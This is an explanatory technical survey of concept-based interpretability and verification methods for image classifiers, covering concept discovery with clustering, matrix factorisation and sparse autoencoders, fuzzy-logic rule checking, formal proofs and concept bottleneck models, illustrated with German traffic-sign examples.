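*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which examines one class at a time:

1. Cut photographs of the class into segments at several resolutions.
2. Run every segment through a trained network and record its activations in one layer.
3. Group segments with similar activations, usually by k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
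4. Discard segments that differ too much from the rest of their cluster.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster.

*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, by default takes 50 images per class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It groups the resulting 7,250 segments per class into 10 concepts.

ACE might well find the patch that marks a class in Dankworth and colleagues' copy of GTSRB. The patch covers 25 pixels, close to the 29-pixel average for the finest segments of a 48×48 image. Because the patch appears in every image of the class, its segments could form their own cluster, even if nobody suspected the patch was there.

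Rarer cues are harder to find. In the 2019 paper's example of police vans, asphalt appears in almost every image and forms a cluster, while grass that appears in only one image should be removed. But if a classifier relied on a sticker that only a few "30" signs carry, step 4 might remove the sticker too. Blur is also hard to find because it is not a segment. Segments of blurred signs could form a separate cluster, but a person would probably see digits in them and call the cluster "digits".

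### Splitting activations into parts

K-means has to put a segment that shows both a ring and a digit into a single cluster. *CRAFT* (2022) describes each activation as a mixture instead. The program records the activations of random image crops, for example from photographs of parachutes in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), as the rows of a matrix $A$. It then searches for a small number of parts, the columns of $W$, and for the amount of each part in each crop, the entries of $U$:

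$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \|A-UW^{\top}\|_F^2$$

The expression sums the squared differences between the true and the reconstructed activations. The method is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) because neither the parts nor the amounts may be negative.

Suppose a layer has three channels. Two parts, $p=(1,1,0)$ and $q=(0,1,2)$, reproduce these crops exactly:

| Crop | Activations | Amount of $p$ | Amount of $q$ |
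|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Digit | (0, 3, 6) | 0 | 3 |
| Ring and digit | (1, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

If negative numbers were allowed, the vectors $(1,2,2)$ and $(1,0,-2)$ would reproduce the crops equally well. But one stands for "ring plus digit" and the other for "ring minus digit", which are hard to interpret. Requiring non-negative numbers rules this solution out.

Every complete "30" sign contains both a ring and a 3, so a single part could cover both. Crops that show only one of them let the program separate the ring from the 3. To analyse a new image, the program keeps $W$ fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each part that best reproduce the image's activations.

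### Sparse autoencoders

A layer may represent more concepts than it has channels, which is called superposition. For example, two channels can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart if the concepts rarely occur together. A sparse autoencoder therefore learns a dictionary with more entries than the layer has channels, but uses only a few of them for each activation.

It consists of an encoder, which computes an amount $z_i$ for each entry, and a decoder, which reconstructs the activation $h$ from the entries:

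$$z=\max(0,\;W_e(h-b)+c),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,z+b$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary entries, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the amounts:

$$L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest amounts. For the 300-value layer of the IDSIA network, a dictionary five times as large would have 1,500 entries, and perhaps 20 of them would describe a given sign.

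The penalty can merge concepts that occur together. Suppose that "triangular" and "red border" are perpendicular entries of length 1 and that a sign's activation is their sum, so the total penalty is 2λ. A single entry of length 1 halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with an amount of $\sqrt2$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Every triangular sign in GTSRB has a red border, so the dictionary may contain "red-bordered triangle" and no separate entry for the shape. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list such merging among the known failures, along with splitting, in which one concept is spread over several components.

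Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write clustering, factorisation and sparse autoencoders as one problem. All of them minimise the same reconstruction error and differ only in their restrictions:

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| ACE (k-means) | Each activation uses exactly one entry |
| ICE (principal component analysis) | The entries are perpendicular |
| CRAFT (NMF) | No entry or amount is negative |
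| Sparse autoencoder | An encoder computes the amounts, and at most $K$ are above zero |

None of these restrictions mentions people. If the components match human concepts, it is because the network's activations happen to have that structure.

### Linking concepts across layers

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis connect the concepts they discover in different layers. They segment images by clustering the network's own activations. They start at the deepest layer and divide each segment further at each earlier layer, so the segments get smaller towards the input. They then cluster the segments within each layer and train a concept vector for each cluster.

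The weight of a link between two concepts is an adapted TCAV score. It is the share of the later concept's segments for which a small step along the earlier concept's vector would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. In a VGG-16 network, "wheel" and "asphalt" contributed to a concept of wheels on the road, which belonged to the class "tow truck". In the last layer, the networks typically had about two concepts per class, often the object and its background. In a sign classifier, a strong link between a background concept and the class "30" would be an important finding.

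Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by suppressing them on 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, but random directions are an easy baseline to beat here too.

Kowal and colleagues also investigated why a ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. They compared segments of the photograph with the concepts of both classes, layer by layer. The wheels and handlebar were closer to tricycle concepts, but the background and the collapsible hood were closer to rickshaw concepts from the second analysed layer onwards. They say this may have caused the error, but do not report testing it by removing the hood from the photograph. An engineer could use the same method on an "80" sign that the classifier labels as "30", to decide which part of the photograph to edit first. Analysing four layers took about 15 minutes per class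 on average, and analysing all layers took 36 hours.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a component reflects something in the network, training the autoencoder again should find it again. Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on activations of the vision model DINOv2, changing only the random seed. They paired up the entries of the resulting dictionaries as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs:

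| Method | Variance explained | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of NMF that also accept negative activations. They were much more stable than the ordinary autoencoders but reconstructed the activations less well.

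As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret an average similarity of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear and the other half are new. The same average could also result from every pair being moderately similar. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that features fell into two distinct groups, those with close matches and "orphans" with no counterpart. The orphans were often interpretable, so a single run probably misses concepts that another run would find.

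The archetypal autoencoder was meant to solve this problem. Each of its entries is a weighted average of cluster centres from the data, and the relaxed version allows small deviations. According to Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, however, every run starts from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins. They gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same starting point and measured the distance between runs, where 0 means identical dictionaries:

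| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Distance between runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, same start as archetypal | 0.068 |

The shared starting point therefore explains the stability better than the archetypal restriction does. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal autoencoders random starts on a language model, the runs converged about half as fast as ordinary ones. Their vision experiment used only photographs of rabbits, and they did not vary the settings, so the restriction may help elsewhere. But agreement between runs with the same starting point is not evidence that a component is real. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring a guarantee that independent runs with unlimited data will produce approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its entries.

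Archetypal autoencoders also did better in a test by Fel and colleagues, who made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own component. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal version was right 94% of the time and TopK 81%. TopK's 81% is less impressive than it looks, because with 20 kinds of object, each is absent from 80% of the collages on average, and always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time. With nine kinds, the smallest number they used, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time.

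### Comparison with labels and untrained models

Klotz and colleagues compared components with concepts that people had labelled in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. For each concept, their program selected up to three components and predicted that the concept was present if any of them was active. This rule works for a concept with variants, such as near and distant cars, but not for one that requires two components at once, such as "red" and "border".

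They also used an image generator to make pairs that differed in one property, such as a bird with a solid or a spotted breast, and measured whether the selected components switched on and off with that property. The autoencoders had dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. With TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, agreement with the labels increased up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary evidently contains more components that match a label without responding to the property itself.

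All the autoencoders matched the labels much less closely than linear probes trained on the same activations. An engineer who already has labels for "triangular" is therefore better off using a probe and keeping the autoencoder for properties without labels.

Klotz and colleagues repeated the measurements with an untrained autoencoder. Agreement with the labels fell clearly, and the response to edits fell almost to zero. But of three scores used in earlier work, two barely changed on at least one dataset, and the third was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the images that activate trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained components were clearer in two of the four layers, but many remained ambiguous in the other two.

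Both experiments used a trained vision model. Testing whether the components depend on what the model has learned requires a comparison with an untrained model, like the untrained AlexNet in the probe experiments. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a negative result from this kind of comparison for language models. Before concluding that a sign classifier has learned a discovered component, an engineer should train another autoencoder on an untrained copy of the classifier and see whether equally convincing components appear.

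### Giving a component a name

A discovered component is only a vector until someone names it. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested how well a language model can do this:

1. Divide each image into a 4×4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
2. Show a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate the component, together with the activation in each square, and ask for the common concept.
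3. Give a language model only that concept and the captions of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation in each square.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

They applied this to three types of autoencoder, three vision models and three datasets. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations, although the autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore did not guarantee components that the language model could name well. The captions may partly explain the poor names, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a component with a low score may still be interpretable. The captions did contain relevant information, since shuffling them in one combination reduced the score from 0.35 to about 0.

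Sixteen people did a similar task for two components. For "water", the language model scored 0.88 and people averaged 0.63. For "branches", the model scored 0.66 and people averaged 0.51. Across 14 images, people's scores and the model's had a correlation of 0.62, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

A high score would not prove that a name is right, either. In GTSRB, "yellow" and "square" both fit only the priority-road sign, so they would predict activity in the same grid cells and could both score well for the same component. Someone could therefore give the component's vector the wrong meaning. This reverses the problem of specifying a concept for a probe, where someone chooses the meaning first and may then find the wrong vector.

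The captions also restrict the possible names. Chiaburu and colleagues told the captioning model to describe textures, shapes and colours. If a component responds to motion blur and no caption mentions blur, the language model has to name the component after something else the images share. Most of the names were rather generic.

### A missing concept or a wrong name

Suppose a classifier relies on motion blur to recognise "30" signs. An engineer who checks only the 43 sign concepts will not find this. An autoencoder might produce a component that responds to the blur, but if the photographs that activate it most all show blurred "30" signs, the engineer may name it "digit 3". This mistake is worse than missing the blur, because the engineer then treats a shortcut as evidence that the classifier recognises the digits.

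To avoid this, the engineer can write down at least one rival name and test images for which the names predict different activations:

| Image | "Digit 3" | "Blurred sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred "30" | active | active |
| Sharp "30" | inactive if the name is wrong, active if it is right | inactive |
| Blurred "80" | inactive | active |

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents autoencoders as a source of hypotheses for controlled experiments. Once a component has a name, it needs the same controls as a probe's vector and a separate test of whether it affects the classifier's output.

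Discovery methods can also miss concepts. Lee and colleagues write that unsupervised methods achieve completeness by design, but these methods are trained to reconstruct the classifier's activations, not its decisions. Suppose the activation for "ring" typically varies by 1 and has a weight of 1 in the logit, while the activation for "blur" varies by 0.1 and has a weight of 10. Both change the logit equally, but blur accounts for a hundredth as much variance in the activations. An autoencoder that explains 89.5% of the variance could leave blur out entirely.

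Fel and colleagues compared the dictionaries with what classifiers use by finding, for each class, the entry most similar to the class's weights in the final layer. The average similarity for TopK autoencoders was between 0.13 and 0.33 in three networks, even with dictionaries of up to about 32,000 entries. Low similarity does not prove that anything is missing, since a class that combines nine perpendicular entries equally has a similarity of only 0.33 with each. A more direct check is to replace the activations with their reconstructions and run the rest of the classifier. If the predictions change, the dictionary lacks something that the classifier uses. If they do not, blur could still be missing, because the digit may be enough to classify ordinary "30" signs correctly. Discovery alone therefore cannot justify a safety case's assumption that its list of concepts is complete.

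## Testing rules stated in terms of concepts

Concepts that people have named can also appear in rules. After training, a probe can stay attached to its layer and convert the activations for each new image into a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for "octagonal". Each probe adds an output alongside the classifier's 43 classes without changing the classifier's weights or predictions. An engineer can relate these outputs in a requirement such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, the class is 'stop'". Checking the requirement on a new image takes no labels because it only compares the outputs with each other.

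Most networks output too few concepts to be tested against such rules. A pedestrian detector marks people but not their eyes or arms, so without probes nobody could test it against Schwalbe's example rule, "eyes usually belong to a movable object". Schwalbe and Schels proposed assigning concepts to a network's internal representation partly to make formal verification possible.

### Does size change the embedding?

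A rule can also require that some property makes no difference. For example, a pedestrian detector should be able to use the same representation for near and distant legs. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) tested this for the concepts leg, arm, foot, hand and eye. The networks were the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16, and Mask R-CNN, which locates objects.

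The photographs came from MS COCO, where annotators had marked people's joints. Schwalbe estimated each person's full height in pixels from the distances between joints, assuming standard body proportions. When she had several estimates, she took the largest, because a limb that points towards the camera looks too short. This worked for about 46% of the annotated people. She sorted these people into "far", "middle" and "close" groups, with the largest people in each group about twice the size of the smallest. For each body part, she then trained one probe on all sizes and one on each group.

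In the best layers, the single-size vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 to the vector for all sizes, and the "far" vector deviated most. Training on one size generally did not improve results on that size compared with training on all sizes, and sometimes made them worse. The all-size probe's IoU differed between the size groups, but no more than Schwalbe expected, given that errors on small objects lower IoU more. She concludes that the networks represent body parts mostly independently of size.

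The similarities alone are weak evidence that the network represents a concept similarly at different sizes. Two vectors that each have a similarity of 0.7 to a third can be perpendicular to each other, since their own similarity can be as low as 2 × 0.7² − 1 = −0.02. The all-size probe was also trained on images from every group, which makes some similarity likely. The failure of specialised training is better evidence, because it should have helped if the network had separate representations. Training a probe on "far" and testing it on "close" would be a more direct test. Mikriukov and colleagues later found separate clusters for near and distant cars in two object detectors, though vectors in different clusters can still have much in common.

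The result concerns how Mask R-CNN represents a leg, so it does not establish that the model finds distant pedestrians as reliably as near ones. The IoU values can't settle that, because IoU itself penalizes small people, and a real weakness in detecting them would look much like that penalty.

### Rules with truth values between 0 and 1

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. For every pixel $p$, they required

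$$\big(\text{eye}(p)\lor\text{arm}(p)\lor\text{wrist}(p)\lor\text{leg}(p)\lor\text{ankle}(p)\big)\rightarrow\text{person}(p)$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\rightarrow$ means "implies". Five probes supply the left side. The object detector supplies the right side, because every pixel inside a box that it labels "person" receives the confidence of that box. If the probes find an arm where the detector has found nobody, the detector may have missed a person.

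Ordinary (Boolean) logic needs a cut-off that turns each output into true or false. Fuzzy logic calculates with the values themselves, and there are several ways to do so. Suppose that at one pixel the outputs for "eye" and "arm" are both 0.4, the other probes give 0, and the value for "person" is 0.1:

| Logic | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ implies $b$ | Body part | Rule fulfilled | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
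| Boolean, cut-off 0.5 | true if either is | false only if $a$ is true and $b$ false | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gödel | $\max(a,b)$ | $\max(1-a,b)$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Product | $a+b-ab$ | $1-a+ab$ | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(1,a+b)$ | $\min(1,1-a+b)$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The alarm is 1 minus the rule's truth value. Boolean logic discards both weak signs of a body part, while product and Łukasiewicz logic combine them into an alarm above 0.5.

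The form of the implication matters too. Product logic has another version, $\min(1,b/a)$, which gives 0.5 when the value for a body part is 0.02 and the value for a person is 0.01, so the rule seems half broken at a pixel that probably contains neither. Implications of this kind caused many false alarms in preliminary experiments, so Schwalbe and colleagues used the versions in the table.

They ran the rule on Mask R-CNN and on EfficientDet D1, a smaller detector. To judge a whole image, they averaged the alarm over windows of 33×33 pixels and took the highest average. An image counted as faulty if the detector had missed people on at least half of the pixels in some window. The table compares Boolean and product logic, both with calibrated probes, meaning that the researchers had adjusted the outputs to match how often the probes are right:

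| Measure | Mask R-CNN, Boolean | Mask R-CNN, product | EfficientDet, Boolean | EfficientDet, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for pixels | 0.830 | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.847 |
| AUC for images | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.676 | 0.696 |
| F1 for images, alarm threshold 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.243 | 0.411 | 0.523 |
| F1 for images, best threshold | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.749 | 0.753 |

Fuzzy logic helped considerably at the default threshold but hardly at all at the best one, so it is mainly useful to engineers who have no labelled images for tuning the threshold.

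Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors, which is generous for Mask R-CNN. They report that 27.7% of the images were faulty, and at that rate flagging every image gives an F1 score of 0.43, close to the best result of 0.465. EfficientDet's F1 scores are higher partly because it was the weaker detector, and F1 rises with the share of faulty images. AUC does not depend on that share, but 0.696 is modest when guessing gives 0.5. With a strict threshold for EfficientDet, however, at least 95% of the alarms were correct and the rule still caught at least 10% of the faulty images, which could be useful for choosing images to inspect.

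A second rule, that every detected person should have a body part, was meant to find boxes that contained no person. For Mask R-CNN, the AUC was 0.93, but the best F1 score was only 0.25. Because 1.6% of the boxes were false, even a good ranking produced many false alarms for each correct alarm.

Looking at the worst violations may be the most practical use of the method. The researchers did this and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and that Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an obstacle divided a person into separate visible parts. They suggest adding such images to the training data.

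### Searching for inputs that break a rule

These tests only cover photographs that someone has collected. In a 2025 position paper, Dankworth and colleagues propose searching for violations with an adversarial attack that seeks the smallest image change that makes a rule false, rather than the smallest that alters the class. For example, an altered image breaks the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" if the classifier no longer labels it "stop" but the outputs for "red" and "octagonal" remain high.

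An altered image breaks the rule "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" if the classifier still labels it "stop" but the probe no longer detects an octagon. Because the class has not changed, the same image would be a failed attempt in an ordinary attack.

Fuzzy logic makes the search possible with existing attack methods, because the truth value of a rule has a gradient. With outputs $r$ for "red", $o$ for "octagonal" and $s$ for "stop", product logic gives the first rule the truth value

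$$F=1-r\,o\,(1-s)$$

Suppose $r=o=0.9$ and $s=0.95$, so $F$ is about 0.96. Lowering $s$ reduces $F$ at a rate of $ro=0.81$, while raising $r$ reduces it at only $o(1-s)=0.045$, so the search starts much like an ordinary attack on the class. Once $s$ has fallen to 0.2, the rate for $r$ is 0.72, and keeping the concept outputs high matters almost as much as lowering the class output. Łukasiewicz logic would be a poor choice here because its truth value for the original image is exactly 1 and stays there under small changes, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no initial direction.

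Dankworth and colleagues prove that ordinary attacks are a special case of theirs in which the rule has no concept condition. They also prove that adding concept conditions never enlarges the set of class outputs that count as a success, but a smaller set does not make its members easier to find. In the 2025 paper, they only hypothesize the claims that matter in practice, which are that the search becomes more efficient and that retraining on the inputs it finds improves both robustness and compliance with the rules. That paper contains no experiments, only plans for some on GTSRB, ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The networks trained with telltale patches come from the 2026 version.

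The researchers also point out that retraining the network changes its activations, so a probe trained beforehand may stop working. They suggest freezing the layers up to the probe or retraining the probe along with the network.

### Proving a rule for a whole region

A search can miss violations because it tests only finitely many points, such as those produced by test images, but a proof can rule out violations at every point in a stated region. Suppose that a layer has two values, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both between 0 and 1. The classifier outputs "stop" if $h_1+h_2>1.5$, and a probe outputs "octagonal" if $h_1>0.4$. Whenever the classifier outputs "stop", $h_1>1.5-h_2\geq 0.5$, so the probe also outputs "octagonal".

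Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, applied the same idea to a ResNet-18 with ten classes. One of their rules was that if the class is "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than "ears". They took the concept vectors $q$ from CLIP's text encoder, so they needed no labelled images for them, and fitted a linear map from the ResNet's activations $w$ to CLIP's activation space, $z=Mw+d$. A solver then looked for a point $w$ that met three conditions:

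1. Each of its 512 values lies within the range found among images that the network classifies as trucks.
2. "Truck" has the highest logit.
3. With the concept vectors scaled to length 1, $z\cdot q_{\text{ears}}>z\cdot q_{\text{wheels}}$.

If no such point exists, the rule holds throughout the region. The ResNet's final part is a single linear layer, so all three conditions are linear. The solver therefore took at most a few seconds per rule. A network with several layers after the probe would need a more powerful solver.

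The choice of region limits how useful such a proof is. Even if two activations are always equal in real images, the region contains points where one is at its maximum and the other at its minimum, and a violation at such a point may not correspond to any photograph. A new photograph can also produce activations outside the region, where the proof does not apply. According to Mangal and colleagues, nobody knows a sound and complete way to describe the set of realistic inputs mathematically.

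| Approach | What it examines | What follows if it finds no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on samples | Collected images | The rule holds on those images |
| Searching for counterexamples | Altered versions of those images | This search failed, but violations may exist |
| Formal proof | Every point in a stated region | No violation exists in that region |

### Probe, rule or network?

The main objection to all three approaches is that a violation shows that some outputs are inconsistent, but does not show whether the fault lies in the probe, the rule or the network. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their probes were the weakest part of the experiment, with IoU values between 0.14 and 0.44 even at the best threshold, while the detectors' person regions scored 0.68 and 0.81.

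Suppose that the probes find a sign red and octagonal, but the class is not "stop". The photograph might show any of these:

| Photograph | Predicted class | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | "yield" | The network |
| Round "no entry" sign | "no entry" | The probe for "octagonal" |
| Red octagonal advertisement | any | The rule |

People can check the rule by labeling both the concepts and the correct class in the images that caused an alarm. If the labels break the rule, the rule needs an exception. Schwalbe and colleagues found violations where Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. A puppet has arms but is not a person, so a detector that finds no person there is right. Testing on GTSRB could not reveal such a fault in the stop-sign rule, because the dataset's only octagonal signs are stop signs.

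If the rule is correct for the image, the engineer can compare the probe's output with the label. When the output is wrong, the engineer can try other probes, trained on different images or with a different loss. If any of them gets the image right, the fault would lie in the first probe. If they all fail, the layer may not represent the concept well enough, which would be a finding about the network.

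An output from outside the network can help separate the two. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network to detect stop signs and require the network under test to slow the car down whenever the second network detects one. They recommend training the second network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. However, the second network's output does not show how the first network represents a stop sign.

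In the remaining case, the rule and the concept outputs are correct, but the classifier predicts the wrong class even though the concepts were available in the layer. Removing or adding the concepts' directions, or editing the photograph, can show whether the later layers use the concepts.

To help with attacks, Dankworth and colleagues suggest that an engineer run one search against the class output, one against the concept outputs and one against the rule, then compare the resulting images. They expect probes to be easier to attack than the logic that connects concepts and class, because concept outputs are noisy. Without the comparison, retraining might only repair the network's response to images that fool a bad probe.

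Some classifier errors do not violate the rule. If stickers hide the corners of a stop sign, the probe may miss the octagon and the classifier may miss the sign. The condition "red and octagonal" is then false, so the rule counts as fulfilled. Probes are particularly prone to such joint failures because they use the same activations as the classifier. Finding these failures requires labelled images.

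A proof does not remove these problems. Suppose that $h_1$ in the two-value example responds to the word STOP, which training a probe on GTSRB could easily fail to separate from the octagonal shape. The proof would still be correct, because it uses only the inequality $h_1>0.4$. Whether $h_1$ stands for octagonal plates has to be tested empirically.

Mangal and colleagues say their verification is sound only with respect to the map that assigns concepts to activations. They validate the map on test images, for example by checking how often "wheels" scores higher than "ears" in photographs of trucks. The map from the ResNet to CLIP explained 79% of the variance and sometimes failed. CLIP recognised the plane in one photograph, but the ResNet's activations for the same photograph gave "ship" when mapped into CLIP's space.

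The same limit applies to models that apply explicit rules to predicted concepts. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes how to verify that such a model never predicts both "black wings" and "white wings" for the same bird. A model that predicts only "white wings" for a black-winged bird still passes this check.

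## Classifiers built to predict concepts first

Engineers can build a classifier that predicts the class only from its outputs for named concepts, instead of searching a finished classifier for concepts it may not use. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

The model consists of two functions. The concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into a vector of concept outputs $\hat c$, and the label predictor $f$ turns that vector into a class $\hat y$:

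$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)=f(g(x))$$

With the 43 GTSRB concepts, a "30" sign should give values near 1 for "white", "red border", "round", "3" and "0", and values near 0 for the other 38. The label predictor $f$ receives only these 43 values, not the image. Developers can convert almost any network into this kind of classifier by giving one of its layers one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept's label. According to Fraunhofer IKS, an expert can write $f$ by hand as a set of rules in simple cases.

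Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

| Scheme | What $g$ learns from | What $f$ learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept labels | true concept labels and classes |
| Sequential | concept labels | the finished $g$'s predictions and classes |
| Joint | concept labels and classes | $g$'s predictions and classes, while $g$ is still changing |

Joint training minimises one combined loss, where $L_Y$ penalises wrong classes and $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts:

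$$\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

If $\lambda$ is close to 0, the result is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. If $\lambda$ is very large, the scheme approaches sequential training.

On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the birds, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%. On knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis, the bottleneck models did as well as the ordinary network or slightly better. They also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes on the ordinary network did. Their error on the bird attributes was 3%, compared with 9% for the probes.

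A person can also overwrite a wrong concept output and let $f$ recompute the class. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a 0-to-3 grading scale.

Koh and colleagues tested for reliance on shortcuts by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapping the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Several species have black wings, so "black wings" appears against several backgrounds, and the background predicts the concept less well than it predicts the species. This protection disappears when a concept belongs to a single class, as "octagonal" does to stop signs in GTSRB, because anything that accompanies the class accompanies the concept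 just as reliably.

### A concept bottleneck for German traffic signs

Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on GTSRB with sequential training. They rounded each of $g$'s outputs to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$, a small network with two hidden layers. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture as $g$. They repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds.

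| | Bottleneck model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% |
| Best accuracy | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Average recall over the classes | 95.72% | 98.63% |

The bottleneck model made almost three times as many errors on average. Costa de Araujo and colleagues blame the rounding and a lack of fine-tuning. They then compared concepts and classes for all 12,630 test images:

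| | All 43 concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

They interpret the large numbers on the diagonal as a sign that the model is coherent. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because all images of a class with correct concepts give $f$ exactly the same input. This means $f$ labels either all of them correctly or none, and it only had to learn 43 descriptions, one per class, to reach zero.

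The 12,288 images are also weaker evidence than they seem. The concept labels come from a table of classes, so $g$ could get all 43 right by recognising only the class.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues find the 57 cases particularly worrying, and argue that a high number of them would mean the model's explanations are not trustworthy. In their example, the model correctly labels an "end of 80" sign but predicts a red border that isn't there, perhaps because of the dark background. The label predictor receives only the concepts, not the image, so it must have reached the right class from the remaining concepts. The faulty description differs from "end of 80" only in the red border and from the "80" limit only in the diagonal stripes, so it is equally close to both. The label predictor learned from $g$'s predictions, and may have learned that stripes are the more reliable clue.

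The 57 cases therefore show that a correct class does not guarantee a correct explanation. They are rare, about one in 217 correctly classified images. Most concept errors changed the class, so the model correctly classified only a sixth of the 342 images with at least one wrong concept.

### Errors that the runtime rules miss

Named outputs allow a program to check each prediction while the car is driving. Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose that every sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, at most three numbers and at most three symbols. If the outputs break a rule, the program can flag the prediction. The researchers also propose the number of wrong concepts as a measure of how severe an error is. Their four examples show the limits of both proposals:

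| Sign | Predicted class | Wrong concepts | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | yield | 1 (misses the construction symbol) | 0 |
| End of 80 | end of 80 | 1 (false red border) | 0 |
| Ice or snow | keep right | 7 | 0 |
| Priority road | no entry | 3 (misses colour, border and shape) | 2 |

The rules catch the error on the priority-road sign, which is partly covered and in shadow, because the model predicted neither a colour nor a shape, and no sign lacks both. They miss the errors on the blurry sign with seven wrong concepts because the model predicted a round blue sign with an arrow, which is a valid description of a different sign.

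The roadwork sign matters most here, because the classifier is meant for a system that returns control to the driver at construction sites. It was the only roadwork sign that the best bottleneck model missed. Without the construction symbol, the description fits "yield" exactly, so no rule is broken. Errors are measured by the number of wrong concepts, so this one counts as the mildest possible, even though a single wrong concept can be dangerous.

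### One network per concept

In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann and colleagues split $g$ into separate ResNet-18 networks that each learn a single concept, so an engineer can retrain the detector for one symbol without changing the others. They had 44 networks after splitting "triangular" into two concepts.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with the concept and the accuracy on images without it. Its mean was 97.6%, and individual scores ranged from 83.3% for the arrow on "keep left" signs to almost 100% for the word STOP. If the weakest network had no false positives, it missed a third of the arrows. Its test set has only 90 images with that arrow, from three physical signs, so one difficult sign could account for the whole shortfall.

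The researchers then compared ways of deriving the class. The simplest method, called nearest centroid, needs no training and picks the class whose description is closest to the outputs.

| Label predictor | Outputs rounded to 0 or 1 | Continuous outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 96.01% | 97.66% |
| Decision tree | 96.27% | 96.10% |
| Random forest | 96.53% | 97.04% |

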